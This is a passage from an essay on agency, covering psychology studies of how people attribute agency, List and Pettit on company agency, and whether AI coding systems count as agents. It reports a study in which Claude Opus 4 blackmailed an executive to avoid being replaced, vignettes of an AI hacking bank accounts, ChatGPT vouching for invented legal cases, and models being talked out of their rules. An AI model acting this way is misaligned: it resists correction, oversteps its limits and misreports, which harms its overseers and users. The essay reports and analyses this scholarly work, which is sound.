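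The bookkeeper can still be blamed if these arguments fail. He knows the money belongs to the residents, he can see why that matters, and he could have left it alone. On most accounts of responsibility, that is enough, even if there is nothing wrong with him as an agent.

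## How people judge agency and where they go wrong

Arguments about agency often rely on intuitive judgements. Korsgaard's theory looks doubtful partly because a theft planned for months seems fully the thief's own act. Davidson's looks too strict partly because a dog that fetches its lead seems to be acting. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people make such judgements, which are not always reliable.

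### A triangle with a bad temper

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. The researchers made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

They asked 34 women to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". All the others described living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman. She escapes with one of them, and the other breaks down the walls in a rage.

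Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and asked what each was like. All but one used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards and was also asked what kind of person each shape was. All but two described human actions, but their stories varied far more. In one, the large triangle was Man, whom Fate had imprisoned. The instructions prompted both of these groups to see the shapes as people, so only the first group shows what people see without prompting.

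*Perception in dynamic scenes* (2019) describes viewers of the film as almost inevitably interpreting the shapes as agents with intentions, desires and beliefs. The 1944 results don't quite show this, because Heider and Simmel never asked whether the students believed their own stories. One student wrote about a "villain" and a "sweet circle" and was plainly enjoying herself. People who call a triangle angry may mean it no more literally than people who say the sun is trying to come out. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" themselves, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. The students were also right that there were intentions behind the movements, although these were the filmmakers' intentions.

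People can make a similar mistake about a chatbot. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk for a month to an AI companion called Day. The researchers gave Day a goal for each conversation and at first kept these goals secret. Day seemed more intentional to participants when it kept pressing them about their feelings, and one woman said it had "a mind of its own". Some participants were disenchanted when the researchers revealed the instructions. But Day could have had goals even though the researchers supplied them, like the soldier ordered to hold a bridge.

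### Babies who expect the shortest route

Infants interpret moving shapes in a similar way. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (György Gergely and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and used two new scenes. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. Babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these babies looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and had never seen the straight path.

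To check whether babies just find pointless jumps interesting, the experimenters showed other babies the same jump with the obstacle behind the small circle, where it wasn't in the way. When these babies later saw the two new scenes, they didn't look longer at the jump. The babies in the first group therefore seem to have expected the small circle to take the shortest route available. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same result for nine-month-olds.

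Gergely and colleagues concluded that the babies were judging whether the circle behaved rationally. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, thought the babies attributed to the circle only a goal and the ability to move towards it. They pointed out that if something had to be rational to have intentions, there could be no irrational agents. They also wondered what a baby would make of a little man who walked to his target backwards, or cleaned his glasses instead of looking where he was going.

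Two of the original researchers, Csibra and Gergely, soon took a more cautious view. Their 1998 paper, *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, compares two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only where the chicken ended up, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. They suggest that babies begin with explanations of the first kind and add mental states later, though they admit that their experiments can't rule out that babies attribute desires from the start. If they are right, the first idea people have of an agent is close to minimal agency, which requires a goal but no beliefs.

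Efficient movement is a reasonable sign of a goal, and formal tests for goals use a similar criterion, but it can mislead in both directions. The circle had no goal, since an animator had fixed its path, and an agent that acts inefficiently may be hard to recognise. Csibra describes an experiment by Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville in which 12-month-olds watched a real hand open a box and then pick up a toy. When the toy was inside the box, the babies expected the hand to follow the toy to a different box. When the toy was in front of the box, so that opening it was pointless, they had no particular expectation.

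Adults can miss agency when they see no movement. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 patients with brain injuries who made no visible response to commands. The researchers recorded the patients' brain activity while asking them to perform mental tasks, such as imagining playing tennis. In 60 patients, a quarter of the group, the activity matched the instructions.

### What people think goes with what

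Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot, a dead woman and God. In each survey, respondents answered one question, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain, for all 78 possible pairs. Gray and colleagues found from 2,399 completed surveys that 18 mental capacities formed two groups. They called one group Experience, and it included hunger, fear, pain and joy. The other, Agency, consisted of self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents thought God had plenty of Agency but little Experience.

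Some surveys asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated at 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. Gray and colleagues connect these results to the distinction between moral agents, who can do wrong, and moral patients, whom others can wrong.

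The link between Agency scores and punishment is partly built in, because "morality" is one of the capacities in the Agency group, and the correlations compare only 13 characters. They therefore don't show that people hold something responsible because they see it as an agent. A low Agency score also doesn't mean that people think something never acts. Respondents gave the baby a low score, though presumably few of them would deny that babies kick.

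Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that this method shows how people rank characters, not which capacities they think belong together. In four studies with over 1,400 American adults, they had people rate characters such as a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities each. The capacities fell into three groups, which they named body, heart and mind. Several of the proposed requirements for agency ended up in different groups:

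| Capacity | Where it fell |
|---|---|
| Having free will | Body, with hunger and pain |
| Self-restraint, telling right from wrong | Heart, with pride and guilt |
| Working toward a goal, making choices | Mind, with seeing and remembering |
| Having intentions | Spread across all three |

Weisman and colleagues were surprised to find free will grouped with hunger. They suspect that people took free will to mean starting an action without an outside cause, which a beetle can seem to do and a robot may not. This meaning is closer to Aristotle's self-movement than to what Frankfurt or Pereboom meant by free will.

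When Weisman and colleagues used the 2007 method, they found the original two groups again, so the result depends on how researchers ask. Malle's *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (2019) also usually found three groups, in samples that included 148 students and 415 people online. Gray and colleagues' Agency group split into one group for moral and mental self-regulation and another for perceiving, remembering and communicating. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023), with 181 participants, supported two groups again. The exact number of groups may not mean much, because this kind of analysis can only sort the capacities researchers list. It matters more that both Weisman's and Malle's participants separated knowing right from wrong from seeing and remembering things. People who say that something "has agency" could mean either kind of capacity.

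People can hold a machine morally responsible for harm even when they think it has little agency. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated the agency of AI systems above that of inanimate objects and below that of ants, but judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

### Sal and the wallet

*When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, describes an experiment that Joshua Shepherd published in 2015 on what ordinary people think free will requires. Participants read about robots that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Some participants read that the robots feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, and others read that the robots do none of these things. The first group tended to call Sal free and responsible but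 the second did not, whether he stole the wallet or returned it.

The two descriptions differ in several ways, so the result doesn't show whether feelings or conscious deliberation made the difference. Nahmias and colleagues designed their own studies to separate such features. Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019), a blog post about the research, reports that people gave the most weight to conscious experience, especially of emotions. Strawson's account of resentment offers one explanation. If a robot can't care about anything, it is hard to see how it could show anyone goodwill or ill will.

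But people may judge whether something is conscious and whether it is free together, rather than deciding on consciousness first. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, found that changing whether earlier causes determined an agent's behaviour changed how much consciousness people ascribed to it. If people do make the two judgements together, neither is independent evidence for the other.

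Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, concludes that the public doesn't attribute free will to machines, but the evidence is very thin. Twenty-five people in Spain read about John, who sits in a self-driving car without touching the wheel, and answered yes or no to whether the car "acted freely". They also read about John with his hands on the wheel and said whether he had acted freely. They were more willing to say that John had, but Astobiza reports no effect size and puts the margin of error at 20%. "Freely" is also ambiguous, since someone could say that the car drove freely because nobody was steering it, without believing that it had free will.

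### Who robbed the bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. Roughly 160 people read one of three versions, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself. They rated how far the AI and its user had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100:

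| The user chose | The AI chose | Causal rating (AI, user) | Blame (AI, user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and method | Neither | 62, 82 | 47, 87 |
| Goal | Method | 80, 51 | 74, 50 |
| Neither | Goal and method | 78, 48 | 73, 49 |

The effects were moderate to large. The gap in blame was 0.96 standard deviations of the individual differences in the first version, 0.48 in the second and 0.44 in the third. The causal gaps were 0.52, 0.69 and 0.58.

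Letting the AI choose the method made a big difference, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost none. People may have been responding to who chose the crime rather than to who had more autonomy. When the AI chose only the method, the user made an innocent request for money, and the AI decided to break the law to get it. The result therefore doesn't show that people don't care whether an agent's goals are its own. A version in which the AI chose an innocent method would help to separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of choosing the crime.

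In another study, with about 160 new participants, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. An AI that followed a human's detailed instructions for hacking received a blame rating of 47, while a human who followed an AI's detailed instructions received 87. When the hacker had chosen the method, the ratings were 74 for the AI and 94 for the human. So people blamed the human more for the same action. This could be reasonable, because a human can usually refuse an instruction, and people may have doubted that the AI could.

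In a further study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this change lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25. That result is harder to defend, because the user had done exactly the same thing. Adding a negligent developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

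None of these studies measured whether people saw the AI as an agent. People can think something caused a loss without thinking it acted, as they do when a storm brings down a roof.

### Feeling that one did it

People presumably know their own actions better than a robot's, but they misjudge those too. Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published the best-known demonstration in 1999. They seated each of 51 students opposite a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The two rested their fingers on a small board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a pointer around a screen full of little pictures. Every half-minute or so they stopped, and the student rated the stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop".

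The students heard words such as "swan" through headphones. On certain trials the partner forced the pointer to stop on the swan. Students rated these stops as more intentional if they had heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than if they had heard it thirty seconds before or one second after. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people feel they have willed an action when a matching thought comes just before it and they see no other likely cause. Wegner later argued more generally that the experience of conscious will is an illusion and doesn't reveal what caused an action.

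The experiment supports the first conclusion much better than the second. The average rating of the forced stops was only about 52 out of 100, so most students were not convinced that they had made them. The situation was also unusually confusing, because two people had their fingers on one mouse. A student who had just heard "swan" may also have gone along with the partner more willingly. Critics such as Eddy Nahmias and Alfred Mele replied to Wegner that a mistake in special circumstances doesn't show that people are usually mistaken.

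In 2002 Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras looked for a sign of agency that didn't depend on asking people whether they felt in control. Volunteers pressed a key, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and used a clock like Libet's to report when one or the other had happened. The press seemed to come 15 milliseconds later than when it happened alone, and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the gap seemed to shrink to about 189 milliseconds. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the gap seemed to grow to about 308. The researchers called the shrinking "intentional binding", and many psychologists began using it to measure the sense of agency.

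Later experiments suggest that the shorter perceived gap between an action and its result measures something other than a sense of agency. People may perceive a cause and its effect as closer together in time whether or not they intended anything. Marc Buehner found in 2012 that the gap also seemed shorter when a machine pressed the button. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues had people wear virtual-reality headsets and either press a button or watch a virtual hand press it. When they matched what people saw and felt as closely as they could, the effect was the same size in both cases. In 2014 John Dewey and Günther Knoblich also found that the size of the effect didn't predict how much control people said they had.

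There is better evidence that people can act without feeling that they do. In facilitated communication, which became popular around 1990, a helper steadied the hand or arm of someone who couldn't speak while that person typed. Children who had never said a word seemed to write poems, and some seemed to accuse their parents of abuse. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to 12 autistic people and their helpers, sometimes giving each a different picture. The typed answers were never correct when the helper hadn't seen the picture shown to the autistic person, and they sometimes named a picture only the helper had seen. The helpers were choosing the words, though they believed they were only holding an arm.

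### Whether a whale is a fish

In 1818 a New York court heard the case of a merchant who had refused to pay an inspection fee on barrels of whale oil. The law applied to "fish oil", and he argued that whales are not fish. A naturalist testified in support of this, but the jury decided that whales are fish. The jurors may have been a good authority on what New Yorkers meant by "fish", but their verdict didn't change the anatomy of whales.

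Studies of attribution can show what people ordinarily mean by "agent" or "free", but not that people are right about what agency requires. The ordinary meaning matters to an argument like Steward's, which appeals to how people think of agents.

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is not a property of an individual. They think it depends on how people treat one another and whom they hold to account, and can vary with the observer. This is plausible for a status such as legal guardian, which exists because people recognise it, but much less plausible for acting itself. The parents, teachers and helpers who believed in facilitated communication treated the children as the ones writing the messages. Wheeler and colleagues showed that this belief was wrong by checking who had seen which picture, and it would have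 been wrong even if nobody had checked.

Attribution studies can also show when a judgement is poor evidence. If people find a user half as responsible for a theft once they hear that the AI has two parts, a philosopher shouldn't rely much on how responsible that user seems. The judgement that a three-year-old at a chessboard is doing something is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the child. She reaches for the knight, and if somebody moves it, she reaches for it in its new place.

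## Applying the tests to companies and AI systems

People's verdicts on a machine can change with the wording of a story about it, so it is safer to apply the tests to a hard case one at a time. The table gives verdicts for six of the eight cases. "Own goals" means goals that guide the thing from within, even if someone else supplied them. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on which theory a person accepts.

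| | Action | Competence | Own goals | Reflection | Free will | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes* | Narrow | Yes* | No | No | No |
| Dog | Yes* | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear* | No |
| Toddler | Yes | Limited | Yes | Not yet | Unclear* | Hardly* |
| Psychopath | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Unclear* |
| Company | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Unclear* | Yes* |
| AI coding system | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Unclear* | Unclear* | No* |

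Davidson would change the dog's first verdict to "no" because dogs have no language, and anyone who thinks all action requires beliefs and desires would do the same for the bacterium. Pereboom would probably put "no" for every entry in the free will column. Nearly all the verdicts for the company and the AI system have asterisks, because people doubt that a company does anything beyond what its members do and that the right kind of inner state produces an AI system's behaviour.

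### Three directors and a bakery

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that "the company decided" is often more than shorthand, unlike "the average family has 1.8 children". Much of their case depends on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a bakery chain has three directors. They agree that it should open a shop in a new town if the town has enough customers (*p*) and the company can afford the rent (*q*), but not otherwise. They vote like this:

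| | Enough customers (*p*) | Affordable rent (*q*) | Open the shop (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts *p*, a majority accepts *q*, and a majority rejects *p* and *q* together. If the company took the majority view on every question, it would contradict itself.

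This contradiction need not be rare. If each director is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views about *p* and *q*, 6 of the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sets of votes (about 9%) produce it. The share approaches 25% as the board grows.

The directors could vote only on *p* and *q* and let the results decide whether to open the shop, but then the company opens a shop that two of the three think it shouldn't. They could vote only on the shop, but then the company has no agreed reasons for its decision. Or they could vote on one question at a time, check each result against the earlier ones, and discuss which result to give up when they conflict.

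In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can meet three conditions and always give complete and consistent answers. The conditions are that the procedure works whatever consistent views the members hold, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. To be consistent, a group must therefore leave some questions open or sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can have a mind of its own, although everything about it still depends on what its members think and do.

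Critics such as Kirk Ludwig think we can explain what groups do entirely by what their members do and intend. Such a critic could say that the directors have merely agreed on a complicated way of deciding things. That is true, but the company's view can still help predict what it will do. Someone who wants to know whether the bakery will open the shop may do better to ask what the company has already committed itself to than what most directors think about the shop. Chai and Railton also allow that an organized group made up of agents can itself be capable of agency.

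### The tests a company passes

On List and Pettit's account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A bakery's accounts can represent how things are, and its budget can specify how they should be, if its staff keep both up to date and act on them. When a manager signs the lease for a shop, the same hand movement is both the manager signing a document and the company renting the shop.

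Companies easily pass the test of task competence, since an aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner that no single employee could design. A company can also keep its goals after the people who chose them have left, or adopt new ones. Nokia began with a wood pulp mill in 1865 and was selling mobile phones by the end of the twentieth century.

A company can do something like reflecting on its motives. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened large numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, largely because the bank set them demanding sales targets. After regulators fined it in 2016, the bank abolished the targets. This resembles Frankfurt's smoker who wants a different desire to move him, though the bank may have only wanted to avoid another fine. The bank did its reflecting through people, so anyone who thinks the reflection belongs only to those people will conclude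 that the bank itself can't reflect on its motives.

Pettit thinks companies can be responsible too, and discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed sloppiness at every level of the company. A manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because English law then required prosecutors to find a senior individual who was guilty, and they couldn't. Pettit argues that a company can be fit to be held responsible when it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. If only individuals can be responsible, there may be much less blame than the harm seems to call for.

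A company can't feel guilt, though, and its shareholders pay the fine. Someone who thinks blame makes sense only for conscious beings will see corporate responsibility as a useful legal device. But it works only because companies, unlike storms, can change what they do in response to it.

### What AI coding systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures competence by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system runs. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

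The exact number is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. A tenfold increase may also not be equally difficult at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

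The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% of projects, and two other recent models on about 21%. The best system managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025.

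AI systems are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, although METR rates newer models as "borderline above the bar" at such work. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, a system that can do a day's programming passes the test of competence.

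### Signs of preferences and plans

A coding system that runs a test, reads the error message, and rewrites the faulty line is adjusting its behaviour to reach a goal, which is enough for action at the lower level. The higher level also requires something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and two studies from 2025 bear on whether AI systems have them.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences among three outcomes in two of the eight possible results, or 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the largest models picked the outcome they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

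Some of the rankings were alarming, since one model seemed to value human lives differently depending on the country. But the models had to pick one of two options, and Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that this result depended heavily on the forced choice. A model that could give a neutral answer tended to value the lives equally. They also found that models' stated preferences often shifted with the format of a question. Consistency alone isn't enough for wanting, since a shop's price list ranks everything in the shop with perfect consistency but wants nothing. The answers to the open questions are better evidence because they connect the ranking to what the models went on to write.

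Researchers at Anthropic examined the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, they found activity that represented the word "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". So something inside the model represented where the line would end and influenced the words that led there, which is much of what the causal theory requires of an intention. The researchers said that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning a piece of software. Still, the result provides a little of the internal evidence that a realist about mental states might demand.

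### A goal that arrives in a message

Users usually choose what a coding system works on. Chai and Railton write that people mostly set the goals of current AI systems from outside, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and the system works out subgoals and plans. A coding system is in roughly the same position as the soldier ordered to hold the bridge. The goal is its own in the modest sense, because that goal guides what the system does for hours without further instructions.

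An AI system that writes software fails Barandiaran and colleagues' more demanding test for minimal agency, because it doesn't build or maintain itself and loses nothing it needs if the software doesn't work. A 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues might suggest otherwise. They gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. The models read that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Many models sometimes tried blackmail even when the replacement would pursue the same goal.

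Lynch and colleagues wrote a scenario that left the models almost no option but blackmail, and the models may have been continuing the story the way thrillers usually go. Still, the blackmail shows that a system can pursue a goal its user never mentioned. It doesn't show that deletion harms the system. Someone with a backup copy could restore the system in minutes, whereas no one can restore a bacterium that has burst.

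### Bread on the mind

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report on their own internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity a model produces for a concept, such as bread. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one. Lindsey also checked that the injection didn't make the model say yes to everything.

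In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model read a sentence about a crooked painting and was asked what word came to mind. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into its answer, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own choice and give a reason for it. It seems to have checked what it had been about to say, rather than just reading the transcript. When it claimed the word as its own choice, it was mistaken, much like the students who thought they had stopped Wegner's pointer.

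A success rate of 20% is low, and other work shows models describing their own processes incorrectly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. People also invent explanations of what they did, so this doesn't rule out reflection. But a system's fluent account of its own reasoning is poor evidence of how it reasoned.

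Frankfurt required an agent to care whether a state moves it, and an agent can notice a state without caring about that. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the quality of one model's work varied with its ethical doubts about the task. Doubts of this kind could be a step towards governing one's motives or just another motive, and these studies don't show which.

### Pressing replay

An engineer can, in principle, save the exact state of an AI system, run it again with the same input and the same random numbers, and have it write the same program line by line. Nobody can do this with a person. By Steward's strict standard, the system settles nothing, because its state, the input and the random numbers already determined what it would write. Changing the random numbers produces a different program but gives the system no more control over which one it writes.

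List's account of free will requires only intentional agency, options to choose from and causal control, and a replay doesn't refute any of these. If the system had judged another design better, it would have written that one. Anyone who thinks a person could have free will in a deterministic universe can't use the replay to deny it to a machine. They would have to find some other difference, perhaps that the machine doesn't judge anything.

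Most people stop short of holding AI systems responsible for their actions. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a grieving customer the wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed in 2024 and made the airline pay. That result was sensible whether or not the chatbot was an agent, since a chatbot has no money and the customer had dealt with the airline.

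Semler's standard for blame requires moral understanding, which good answers about morality aren't enough to establish. A modern AI system can explain why theft is wrong more fully than most adults can, but Levy's anthropologist could also explain the morality of a community whose rules mean nothing to her. For now, it is safer to conclude that AI systems don't meet Semler's standard. That conclusion rests on doubts about their understanding and doesn't rule out that a machine could understand morality.

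### Why some researchers say no

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems aren't even basic agents. They start from Floridi and Sanders's three conditions and add that an agent pursues its own aims through a body engaged with its surroundings. In their view, a bacterium does this, while an AI system stays within the "rigid boundaries" of objectives people have programmed into it.

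The bacterium didn't choose its objective either and can't revise it, so having a fixed, supplied goal can't distinguish the two cases. Formosa and colleagues also say that language models don't adapt to new contexts. A model's stored settings do normally stay fixed after training, but a coding system adapts within a task whenever it abandons an approach that isn't working. Their best remaining reason is that a bacterium has a body to maintain, which means they are treating the demanding version of the "own goals" test as necessary for any agency.

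For full autonomy they also require setting one's own goals, having an adequate range of worthwhile options, and being able to revise one's values. They borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later, and they compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. These are good examples of limited autonomy. But the man acts when he drinks, and a woman brought up always to obey her husband acts when she obeys him, so neither comparison helps to show that AI systems aren't agents.

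Formosa and colleagues allow that future systems could be moral agents in a limited way without being conscious. They imagine a toaster whose designer wired a warning light to come on when the metal gets hot. That toaster is not a moral agent. But a machine might be one if it turned on a light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people, and could do the same in many new situations. They think it still wouldn't be a moral patient, because nothing would matter to it.

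*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) proposes a different test. An agent must be able to hold certain limits that it won't trade for anything, and must have an alarm that stops it when it is about to cross one. Anything without these two features is an instrument, however sophisticated. The alarm can't come from further reasoning, because the reasoning may be what has gone wrong. For example, a pilot stops relying on instruments that contradict each other, while an autopilot carries on calculating.

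Sarma argues that language models trained on human feedback can't treat any value as non-negotiable, because the training combines every value into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said they were.

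If a definitely inaccurate answer loses 100 points and satisfaction can never add more than 99, no amount of satisfaction can outweigh the inaccuracy. A 10% chance of inaccuracy lowers the expected score by only 10 points, so satisfaction could outweigh that, but people also accept small risks to things they would never sell, as when they drive their children to school. A more basic problem is that the score shapes the system during training, but the finished system normally writes its answers without calculating any score. Natural selection also worked by a single measure, roughly the number of surviving descendants, and it produced people who would refuse to betray a friend whatever they were offered.

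So Sarma's argument doesn't prove that the training rules out firm limits. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given system has them, though people have easily talked many systems out of their rules, which is evidence for Sarma's view. Even if Sarma is right about AI, the conclusion concerns a demanding kind of agency. Sarma holds that all agents differ from instruments in being governed by norms, and by that standard a dog fetching its lead is probably an instrument. A company could pass, since Sarma's conditions also apply to institutions. In Toyota's factories, for example, a worker who sees a defect can pull a cord that stops the line.

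### Why others say yes

Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that machines trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a machine learns to give the right output for each input, as when a spam filter learns from emails that people have already sorted. How it classifies one email has no effect on which email comes next. In reinforcement learning, the machine's output changes what it faces next, as a move does in chess, and it learns to exploit those effects over a whole game.

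Modern coding systems go through both kinds of training, or something close to them. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of existing text, which its guesses don't alter. Later they train it on whole tasks, where every command it runs changes what it sees. By Butlin's criterion, the second stage turns the model into an agent. He therefore requires an agent to have a certain kind of goal, one that comes from learning what its outputs lead to. He doesn't require a body, reflection, a moral sense or planning. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, liken non-planning reinforcement learners to people who act quickly and without deliberation.

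Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, makes the strongest claim. One of his examples is Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It proposes its own next task, writes code to carry it out, reads the errors, and saves what works for later. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain its behavior is to say that it has goals, faces alternatives, and acts on its intentions. He concludes that Voyager has "functional free will", which he says doesn't imply consciousness or any power to interrupt physical causes.

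Martela uses Dennett's intentional stance, and Formosa and colleagues use it to reach the opposite conclusion. They say that an AI system's goals, seen this way, are "more apparent than real". Dennett would be unlikely to accept this contrast, because he thinks a pattern that reliably supports predictions is as real as a goal can be. Martela is applying Dennett's test, while Formosa and colleagues think passing it isn't enough. A realist could agree with them and still be impressed by the example of the rabbit in the couplet.

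Martela doesn't think this kind of free will is enough for responsibility. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says AI is getting closer to "being an adult" and increasingly has to decide complex moral questions. He worries that developers pass on their own moral convictions to AI, and he wants them to know enough moral philosophy to do this well.

Van Lier takes a middle position in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, arguing that a language model and its user together form a collaborative agent, because the model writes nothing until someone prompts it and needs a person to judge the result. This described the chatbots of 2023 well. It is less accurate for a system that works for hours and checks its own results, though somebody usually still sets the task. Van Lier also describes laboratories in which an AI system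 designs experiments and a robot carries them out, and leaves open whether they act autonomously or just automate more of the work.

Much of this disagreement would remain even if nobody used the word "agent". Formosa and colleagues could grant Butlin that reinforcement learning produces systems that exploit the effects of what they do, while still denying that such systems have any stake in the outcome. Butlin could agree with that denial, so their disagreement may be mostly about which feature deserves the name. Sarma and Martela disagree about more than the name. If Voyager acts on intentions in anything like the way people do, it should be possible to find out whether it keeps any of them when the reward for dropping them increases.
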